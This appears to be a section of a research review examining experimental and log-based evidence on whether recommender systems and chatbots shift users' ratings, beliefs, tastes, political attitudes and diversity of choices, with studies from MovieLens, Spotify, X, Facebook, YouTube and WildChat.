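The second experiment used a real recommender, which predicted how each of 197 people would rate a show they hadn't seen. The researchers displayed that prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 points, lowered it by 1.5 points, or displayed nothing. Relative to the real predictions, ratings were about half a point higher in the raised group than in the lowered group. Displaying the real prediction had no detectable effect compared with displaying nothing.

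In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points either way. On average, ratings moved 0.35 points for each point of shift. The correlation between shift and rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals, so at least one person's ratings tended to move in the opposite direction to the shift.

Anchoring makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would rate a show 3 without seeing a prediction, and the system displays a 4. If ratings shift by 0.35 points for each point of error in the prediction, they will give it 3.35, and the system will record an error of 0.65 instead of 1. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that such ratings also contaminate the data used for later recommendations.

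This error doesn't necessarily grow. If the system displays 3.35 for the next, equally good show, the person will rate it about 3.12, and after another round about 3.04. Anchoring of this size fades as long as the system bases each new prediction on the last rating. But a company that deliberately kept displaying inflated predictions would keep getting inflated ratings.

Two further findings suggest that people aren't just copying the number. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a numeral reduced the bias, but no design removed it. They also found that the compatible scales of the prediction and the rating explain only part of the influence. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a research talk, reports that displayed recommendations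 also affected how much people would pay for items.

Willingness to pay is closer to a real choice than a star rating, but it can reflect more than taste. Someone who trusts a recommender may reasonably pay more for an item it predicts they will enjoy, and people can anchor on prices too. A better test would be to hide the prediction, wait a few weeks, and see whether people who had seen a high prediction were more likely to choose another episode of the same show. The three experiments ended too soon after people gave their ratings to test this.

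### What a recommendation adds to being seen

Recommendations also affect what people watch, and therefore what they can give feedback on. One reason may be that people notice the recommended items. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) separated this effect from that of the information a recommendation provides, using a six-month experiment with over 1,000 users of MovieLens. MovieLens is a noncommercial site that recommends movies but doesn't host them, so it has no obvious incentive to steer people toward movies they won't like.

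For each user, the researchers randomly divided the 750 movies that the site would have ranked highest into three groups. The site could recommend movies in the first group. It didn't recommend those in the second, but the researchers asked users in surveys how good they expected some of them to be, which brought those movies to their attention. The third group was a control, with neither recommendations nor survey questions.

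Users watched about 1.2% of the control movies, 1.4% of those that appeared only in surveys, and 3.0% of those that the site could recommend. Noticing a movie therefore accounted for only a small part of the effect. Recommended movies may also have caught people's attention when they were looking for something to watch, so information may not explain all of the remaining gap.

The surveys give more direct evidence that information matters. Aridor and colleagues asked people what they expected of a movie, and how sure they were, before and after the site recommended it. When people were very unsure at first, the recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. Recommendations also led people to look for more information. The chance of visiting a movie's details page was 1.2% for control movies and 4.5 percentage points higher for recommended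 ones, while survey questions alone made no difference. People who read the details changed their expectations more.

These results probably understate the effect on beliefs, because the researchers could measure a change in expectations only among people who hadn't already watched the movie. Watching a movie also affected people's expectations of similar ones, but a recommendation alone did not.

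Each user had movies in all three groups, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. But if six months of recommendations had given someone a new taste for horror, their interest in horror movies would have risen in every group, and the comparison would have missed it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that recommendations change beliefs about particular movies, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they change tastes.

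### Narrower listeners, more varied audiences

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared personalized podcast recommendations with recommendations of popular ones in a randomized experiment on Spotify. Personalization narrowed the range of podcasts each person listened to, but made listening more varied across users.

Each person can hear less variety while the differences between people grow. Suppose two people each split their time between news and comedy. If one switches entirely to news and the other entirely to comedy, each hears less variety, and their listening no longer overlaps. A company that measured only variety across its audience would not detect that individual listeners were hearing less variety.

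People's choices can change without any change in their tastes, because choices also depend on what the app offers. The two explanations are even harder to separate when the recommender is learning from the same choices.

### The sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Luo and colleagues studied such a case on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. A campaign to reduce late-night use ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. For it, 28 celebrities recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

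The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive a boost for these clips. Normally, it ranks each video by a score that depends on the user, the video and the context, including the time of day. For the treatment group, it added a constant $b$ to the score of every reminder clip between 1 and 5 a.m.:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b$$

The boost stopped once a reminder appeared in a person's feed, so the platform directly changed at most one of the about 400 videos a typical user gets each day. In samples of 100,000 active users per group, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

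During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. A separate analysis by week, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself, shows how long this lasted:

| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in late-night use | 13.8% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
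| Increase in total use | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | Not detectable |

Most of the treatment group never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing one because of the boost raised late-night use by an amount equal to 93% of the average. That percentage is somewhat misleading because these people were already on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and probably used it at night more than average. The effect is still large for one short clip.

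The reminder may have worked as intended for users who hadn't opened the app at night in the week before the campaign. Their late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, although the result was only marginally significant.

### From a boosted clip to a different feed

Luo and colleagues propose that the campaign revealed interests the recommender had been unable to detect by itself. If the system underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them celebrity videos, so it gets little data that could correct the mistake. The boost showed these people a celebrity, some responded, and the recommender updated their feeds.

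They formalize this with a model in which someone has a fixed taste $\theta$ for a type of content and the system starts with an estimate $m_0$. New data moves the estimate to

$$m = (1-\omega)m_0 + \omega\theta$$

where $\omega$ is larger when the data are more informative. Updating the feed is costly, so the system does it only if $m$ differs from $m_0$ by more than some threshold. Suppose the true taste is 0.6, the estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. Routine data with $\omega = 0.1$ would move the estimate only to 0.24, and the feed would stay the same. Campaign data with $\omega = 0.5$ would move it to 0.4, and the system would start showing more of that content. The new feed would remain in place after the boost ended.

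In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group got about 1.2 more gaming videos a day than the control group, and one more celebrity video every five or six days. The share of videos about books and cars fell. Categories generally gained more if they had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment, as one would expect if the system had classified the treatment group as similar to celebrity fans.

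### Latent demand or changed taste?

Luo and colleagues interpret these results as the discovery of latent demand. People became more likely to watch what the platform recommended in almost every category, with no significant link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertising for celebrities, an alternative the researchers considered, the increase should have been greatest for celebrity videos and similar content. They think the recommender got better at choosing videos within each category.

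That is evidence against advertising as the explanation, but a general increase in appetite for short videos would produce much the same result. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the boosted recommender doesn't control, so people probably hadn't become more attached to the platform as a whole. They could still have developed a habit of watching short videos late at night.

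Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it should repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas the feeds changed in a structured way. But the time of day affects the platform's scores. If the platform tends to show more gaming and anime late at night, people who stay up later will see more of both, even if the system's estimate of their tastes is the same. A late-night habit could then explain both the lasting increase and the new mix of videos. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help test this.

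The latent-demand account also predicts that the campaign should reveal most about people whose interest in celebrities was uncertain. The share of celebrity videos rose most among users who had previously received a moderate number of them, by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two middle groups. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so this result adds little support for the account.

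The decline over time also fits the theory somewhat poorly. In the model, tastes are fixed and the update is permanent, so the benefit should last. But the effect on late-night use roughly halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign. A fading habit would produce this pattern, but so would a recommender that gradually adjusted to newer data.

The model assumes fixed tastes, so it can show that discovery would be enough to produce a lasting effect, but not that people's tastes stayed the same. Three additions to the experiment would help to tell the difference:

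- **Test demand beforehand.** The platform could show a random sample of users a few extra gaming and celebrity videos before the campaign. If they watched them as readily as the treatment group did later, the demand was probably already there.
- **Keep the campaign out of the training data.** For half of those who saw a reminder, the recommender could ignore everything they did that week. If they still watched more afterward, the change in their feeds couldn't be the whole explanation.
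- **Restore the old feed.** After several weeks, both groups could receive recommendations from the same ranking rule, using only data from before the campaign. If the treatment group still chose more gaming videos, the updated feed had changed something about the people, whether a taste, a belief or a habit.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on people's welfare is still an open question. In their model, more viewing is evidence of a better match, but many people who stay up until 3 a.m. watching videos wish they had gone to sleep.

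### Ratings, beliefs and tastes

The evidence is strongest for ratings. Randomized experiments show that a displayed prediction moves the rating someone gives, and that altering the prediction more moves the rating further. The evidence on beliefs is also good, because Aridor and colleagues measured expectations directly and randomized which movies the site could recommend. The evidence on tastes is much weaker. Anchoring can change a rating without changing what someone enjoys, and the lasting change in behavior in the sleep-reminder experiment may have come from discovered tastes, new habits or new preferences.

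## Experiments on social media feeds and political attitudes

Researchers can measure political attitudes away from the platform by asking everyone the same survey questions, which makes these attitudes in one way easier to study than tastes in videos. Gauthier and colleagues used such surveys in a randomized experiment on X and found that its algorithm changed some political opinions. Earlier experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had found little or no effect.

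### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The default, "For you", used an algorithm to reorder posts, hide some, and add others from accounts the user didn't follow. "Following" showed posts from followed accounts, newest first.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their study without X's involvement. They used the survey company YouGov to recruit Americans who were on X at least several times a month. They recorded which feed each person was using, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they mostly or always did.

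Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had started on the algorithmic feed. The trial was therefore really two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it and one that switched it off for people who were used to it. The final survey and a check of whom people followed gave these results:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
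|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

(The last two rows cover fewer people. Only about half of the participants shared their account names.)

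Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel toward their own party than toward the other. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

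A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*) that the effects were small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years.

The effect seems to appear within weeks and then level off. If the same shift happened every seven weeks, it would add up to nearly 0.9 standard deviations in a year, but people who switched the algorithm on ended up about where its long-standing users already were. This comparison is weaker than the randomized ones because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

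About 18% of participants dropped out between the two surveys, and those who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. Gauthier and colleagues calculated Lee bounds and concluded that dropout doesn't explain the results, so the participants themselves seem to have changed.

### New follows as a lasting effect

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feeds and 11% of the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had more posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and more conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%), but only slightly more liberal posts (33% versus 32%). *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found a similar tilt in data from February 2023. The algorithmic feed showed right-leaning accounts more often,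 and left-leaning accounts less often, than expected from how many of each people followed.

People who switched the algorithm on also began following more conservative accounts, particularly activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching it off had no effect. The "Following" feed shows posts from whatever accounts a person follows, so accounts found through the algorithm keep appearing after it is switched off. The extension data support this. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who hadn't switched. There was no such gap before the experiment.

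The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. No participant switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back, so the lasting effect on opinions is inferred from two different groups of people. The order of events is also uncertain, since someone whose views have already shifted may follow conservative accounts as a result.

The new follows also look too few to account for the whole shift. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by about 4 percentage points. If the entire average shift of 0.12 standard deviations came from those people, they would have had to move by more than three standard deviations on average. This calculation is crude because people who already followed one conservative account could have added others. Still, much of the shift probably came directly from what the algorithm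 showed people. That part either lasted without help from new follows or would have faded in a longer study.

### Why switching off can miss a lasting effect

Suppose an algorithm has two effects on a person's opinions. One, $C$, exists only while the person is using the algorithm. The other, $L$, remains afterward, whether through the accounts they follow or because they have changed their mind. For people who have used the algorithm for years, the comparison is

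$$\underbrace{(C + L)}_{\text{still on}} - \underbrace{L}_{\text{switched off}} = C$$

The lasting effect is present in both groups and cancels out. If the algorithm's whole effect is lasting, an experiment that switches it off will find nothing, however many people take part. Switching the algorithm on for people who haven't been using it compares $C+L$ with zero, and so captures both effects. (An effect that fades over a year would still count as lasting in a seven-week study.)

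On X, switching on gave $C+L = 0.12$. Switching off moved opinions by 0.02 in the conservative direction, so $C$ is about −0.02 and $L$ is about 0.14. If opinions had depended only on which feed people were using, the two switches would have had equal and opposite effects. The published estimates differ from that pattern by about 2.9 standard errors, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

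This reasoning assumes that both groups respond to the algorithm in the same way, which may be wrong. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more often college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences left the results much the same. But the main rival explanation for the asymmetry, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who want more control over what they see might both choose the chronological feed and react differently to an algorithm.

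### The null results on other platforms

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, their political knowledge, affective polarization and issue polarization did not change significantly.

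*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a related experiment that cut the content 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight attitudes the researchers had planned to measure changed detectably. Removing reshared posts didn't change attitudes either, according to Grossmann's (2023) interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

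All these experiments changed the feeds of people who already used Meta's algorithmic feeds. They are good evidence that a few months with a different feed wouldn't have changed people's politics much in late 2020, but they provide little evidence about how years of algorithmic feeds had already affected them.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that increased exposure to partisan content. Nearly 9,000 participants used a site built to resemble YouTube, with recommendations manipulated to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme content. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments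 on YouTube*. Their choices on the custom-built site also presumably had no effect on what YouTube itself showed them later.

If opinions shift in proportion to time spent, and X's users averaged 20 minutes a day, a 23-minute session would produce about 2% of the effect found on X, or 0.003 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly a million people per group for an effect that small to be twice its standard error. Opinions may not work like this, and one video can sometimes change someone's mind, but the YouTube results are compatible with a slow effect as large as the one on X. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube study, notes practical limits to the effect sizes academic experiments can detect.

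### Other reasons the results differ

Switching off the algorithm changed people's feeds differently on Facebook and X. On Facebook, people saw more political content with the algorithm off. According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a researcher's blog post, Facebook's algorithm also showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. X's algorithm, by contrast, promoted political content, especially from activists. The experiments could therefore have had different results even if people on both platforms reacted identically to what they read.

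Feeds can affect political attitudes even during a presidential campaign, though people may be harder to persuade in its last months than in the summer of the year before the election. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down the feed. Moving them down made people feel warmer toward the opposing party, and moving them up made people feel colder.

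Both Gauthier and colleagues and Guess and colleagues measured affective polarization, and neither found an effect on it. Their results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the shift on X appeared in opinions about current issues and news. Measures of polarization can also miss a shift that everyone shares. If Democrats and Republicans both move 0.12 standard deviations to the right, the gap between them stays the same.

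The effect also depends on what researchers change in the feed. An expert commenting on the hostility experiment for Science Media Centre Spain argues that changing people's exposure to different ideologies often does little, while targeting hostile posts has a measurable effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) is fairly consistent with this. It tested five redesigned feeds, four of them built specifically to reduce polarization, on 9,386 people in 2024 and found a statistically significant reduction in polarization.

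The like-minded-sources experiment had over 23,000 participants, so a small sample can't explain its null result. Sample size is more of a concern for the positive result on X, which rests on 1,206 people. Gauthier and colleagues did no formal sample-size calculation beforehand. Judging by the published standard errors, if the true effect were half as large as their estimate, a study of this size would have detected it only about 30% of the time. Studies with such a low chance of detecting an effect tend to overestimate it when they do, so the true shift could well be 0.05.

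No one appears to have published a replication by late 2026, though one would help more than further argument about the existing numbers. Most of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the research rigorous. They warned against extending its findings to other countries, occasional users or longer periods. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the experts, saw the results as complementing Meta's experiments rather than contradicting them.

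### Did the algorithm gain from the shift?

These experiments measured attitudes, but X's algorithm learns from likes, replies and other actions. Making people more conservative would have increased the engagement it learns from only if those people then engaged more than they would have with their old opinions. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test this. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. But posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and popular posts may hold people's attention without changing what they think.

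Engagement can also change even when the users themselves don't. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that engagement fell on average and spread more evenly among the accounts each user already knew, because the algorithm was no longer directing everyone's attention to the same accounts.

Persuading people might not raise X's engagement score. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research suggesting that X shows people posts they disagree with because they reply to argue. Someone who comes to agree with such a post might like it instead of replying, and the weights X published in 2023 counted a reply far more than a like. Persuasion could therefore reduce engagement from some users while increasing it from others.

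The experiments also do not show that training selected for the shift. Quattrociocchi suggested that the shift may be a by-product of the attention economy. The company's choices may also matter. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, although they cite earlier research finding that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

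There is better evidence that X's algorithm changed its own future inputs. It showed people new accounts, and some people followed them. Those follows changed which posts later reached these people, and therefore which reactions X could record. This is auto-induced distributional shift in a deployed product, whether or not anyone's opinions changed. The follows alone don't show that the algorithm changed how anyone judges a post, because people who followed a new conservative activist may have had conservative tastes all along.

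Algorithms also affect what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that users learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what there is to read. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that this would affect chronological feeds too. If so, the comparison groups in all these experiments were reading posts the algorithm had helped shape, so the experiments would miss that part of its influence.

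*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing the whole feedback loop. It reports experiments with hundreds of people whose actions updated the rankings. The rankings followed a popularity-based rule, though, so the experiments included no system that could learn to change people in order to get better feedback.

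Researchers could test whether X gained from the shift by repeating the switching-on experiment. They would then show both groups the same posts and compare their engagement, as Google did with its search ads. They would still need X's cooperation to learn whether the algorithm would have selected different posts without that gain.

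## Records of use and the question of growing sameness

The experiments on social media feeds lasted weeks or months. Logs from deployed systems can cover years and millions of people, so they might reveal slow changes that the experiments missed. But the people in the logs decided for themselves whether to follow recommendations or use a chatbot, which makes it hard to tell what the system caused.

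Many researchers have used such records to study whether people's choices or ideas are growing more alike. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 empirical studies of "filter bubbles", in which a personalized system keeps showing people more of what they already like. The studies define and measure filter bubbles so differently that their findings are hard to compare.

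### Narrower people and more similar people

Sameness can mean that one person's choices become more like each other, or that different people's choices do. Suppose Ana listens only to jazz and Ben only to metal. If both switch to an even mix of the two, each listens more broadly than before, but they now listen to the same things. The Spotify podcast experiment found the opposite: each person's listening became less varied, while differences between listeners grew.

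The kind of sameness that helps a system depends on how the system learns. A personalized feed does better when each user becomes easier to predict. A chatbot that gives everyone similar answers and learns from pooled ratings does better when its raters come to agree. If half the raters prefer blunt answers and half prefer gentle ones, either style wins half the comparisons, but if they all come to prefer gentle answers, the gentle style wins every time.

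Raw overlap between people can also mislead, because it tends to rise when each person listens to a wider range of songs. If two people each pick 10 songs at random from 1,000, they will share about 0.5% of the songs that either picked. If they each pick 100, they will share about 5%. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music but that, after adjusting for this effect, adopting Spotify made their listening less alike.

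### Followers of recommendations on MovieLens

Nguyen (2014) describes a test of the filter-bubble idea on the movie site MovieLens, published in full as *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014). The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, which were of movies the site suggested to newcomers, and any ratings from the next three months. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of 10 and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the movies in each block were. They called users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks "followers" and those who had never taken any "ignorers".

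Both groups rated a narrower range of movies over time, but followers narrowed less. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences, and that recommendations can help people keep some variety. In the simulations in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, users' choices narrow even without a recommender. Recommendations reduce the narrowing but also make users more alike.

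The MovieLens result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because users sorted themselves into the two groups by following or ignoring recommendations. Someone who only wants film noir may ignore recommendations for that reason, and their viewing would have narrowed anyway. The comparison also leaves out everyone who took recommendations occasionally. Nguyen and Hui report that users who followed recommendations gave higher ratings too, but this could be partly because seeing a predicted rating pulls people's own ratings toward it.

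### Chosen and recommended music on Spotify

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analyzed about 70 billion song plays by over 100 million users during four weeks. They represented each song as a vector, with songs that often appear on the same playlists pointing in similar directions. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the songs they played and the average of those songs' vectors, so a high score means narrow listening. Someone who splits their plays equally between two songs scores 0.71 if the songs' vectors are at right angles and 0.98 if they are 20 degrees apart.

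The researchers calculated separate variety scores for the music people chose themselves and the music Spotify chose for them. For the vast majority of users, the music they chose themselves was more varied. They also compared the same people a year apart and found that those whose listening had become more varied had shifted toward choosing their own music.

This seems to contradict the MovieLens study, but Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Recommendations may narrow people's listening, or people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. The category of music chosen by Spotify also includes playlists curated by its editors. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects on the variety of people's listening, depending on the type of user, so combining them may hide the difference.

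Narrow listeners were also more likely to leave Spotify, so the average among those who remained could hide real narrowing. Among the least active subscribers, the narrowest listeners left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, while the broadest listeners left at a rate 5 points above it.

### How hard it is to leave a taste behind

If recommenders make people more predictable, as Russell claimed, users might find it harder to move away from an old interest. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for this in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. For each period, Rystrøm adds up a person's ratings of books in a category, weighted by how well each book fits the category. A person counts as having changed preferences if this total goes from more than two standard deviations above their recent average to more than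 two below it. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the totals in between, so it is higher when someone gives more or higher ratings in the category during the change.

After adjusting for how many ratings people gave, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. The dataset covered about 15 million users, but only 50,626 had enough ratings and a large enough change to be included. Rystrøm does not claim conclusive evidence, and acknowledges both this sampling bias and that ratings give an indirect view of a recommender that probably learns more from browsing and purchases.

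The measure also exists only for people who moved away from a category, so any readers Amazon had trapped completely would be missing from the results. And if everyone rated 10% more generously, the barrier would rise by 10% too, even if the recommender and people's tastes hadn't changed.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested a recommender more directly. They took viewing histories from a panel of Americans and had four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, one picking the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

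On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The gap was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right content, and it stayed the same as the bots watched more. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' own preferences explain most partisan viewing. They limit this conclusion to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and note that their histories came only from desktop computers and that the bots compressed months of viewing into a few days.

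They also had bots switch from a far-right viewing history to a moderate one. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after a longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. This test measures how hard it is to change a feed much more clearly than Barrier-to-Exit does, and the sidebar does not seem very hard to change.

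The bots show what YouTube offers someone with a particular history, but not how that person developed it. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, this method couldn't distinguish that taste from a preference the person already had. A real viewer can also pick the one far-right video in a sidebar of 30, which a bot following the top recommendation would miss. So the study is good evidence against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers to extremes, but it doesn't test whether recommendations change what people want.

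### The lock-in hypothesis

A chatbot could make people more alike by learning their beliefs and repeating them back. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this loop could fix a whole population on a false belief. In their model, $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps collecting noisy evidence of their own. The AI also learns from the people's beliefs, and they learn from the AI's, but nobody allows for some of what they hear being their own earlier opinion.

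Let $a$ be the AI's confidence, $h$ each person's confidence, and $p$ the confidence that a participant's own evidence justifies. The AI gives each person's belief a trust weight of $\lambda_1$, and people give the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Then

$$a_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1 h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 a_t$$

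Each round trip from the AI to the people and back multiplies the recycled confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. New evidence soon has almost no effect, and the group settles on a belief determined by early noise. If the factor is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth.

Qiu and colleagues give the example of 100 people and one AI ($N = 101$), where recycled confidence grows if both weights exceed 0.1. With weights of 0.11, each round trip multiplies that confidence by 1.21, so 20 round trips multiply it by about 45.

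If the weights stay fixed as the group grows, this makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may shrink instead, since a poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gives each person a weight of $1/(N-1)$, so that the weights add up to 1, the condition for lock-in becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's belief more than its stated confidence warrants.

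The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. It shows that the group won't settle on exactly the right number. With many people, though, the early errors could largely cancel out, leaving a belief that is overconfident but nearly correct. A misconception that most people share wouldn't cancel out.

Personalizing the chatbot might preserve differences between people. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt to a language model and identifies conditions under which personalization keeps their styles distinct. Qiu and colleagues object that personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, though, one person and one AI lock in only if $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is above 1, a condition much harder to meet than the one for a large group with the same weights.

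### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play both an authority and the 100 people who consulted it, whose opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. The authority read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, opinions became much less varied and ended up near one extreme. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

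Some convergence is to be expected when everyone hears the same summary from a source they were told to trust. The move to an extreme is more surprising, because averaging alone would have left the group near the middle. The same model played every person and the authority, so its biases may have determined which way the group moved.

### Diversity in WildChat after new releases

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. People used the models for free through a website and agreed to share what they wrote. The version the researchers used has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They focused on concepts related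 to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure of diversity picks pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the size of the tree, $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of that branch, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

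They then tested whether the trend in diversity bent downward when the website switched to a new version of GPT. It did at all three switches with enough data. Because most other influences change gradually, they take a sudden bend as a sign that the new version caused it, though they call the evidence preliminary.

The overall trends are less consistent. Messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over time, but the diversity of messages to GPT-3.5 rose significantly on three of the six measures, including the main one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been finding more uses for the models.

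A new version can also change who uses the website and what they use it for. The main measure is very sensitive to such changes because an exact match between two concepts has so much weight in a tree this large. A set of messages whose concepts are all unrelated scores 1, but if a single topic comes to make up 3% of those concepts, the score falls to about 0.45. A modest influx of people with one shared interest could therefore look like a large loss of diversity.

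Qiu and colleagues tried to rule this out by following the most active 1% of users and adjusting for differences between them. All six measures fell after new releases, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Both had p-values of about 0.03, so neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

Even a real decline within individuals wouldn't show that the new version had fed people's own beliefs back to them, because each release changed many things about the model at once. For example, a new version that gives more uniform answers may make people's follow-up questions more uniform without changing what they believe.

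### Following the same chatbot users

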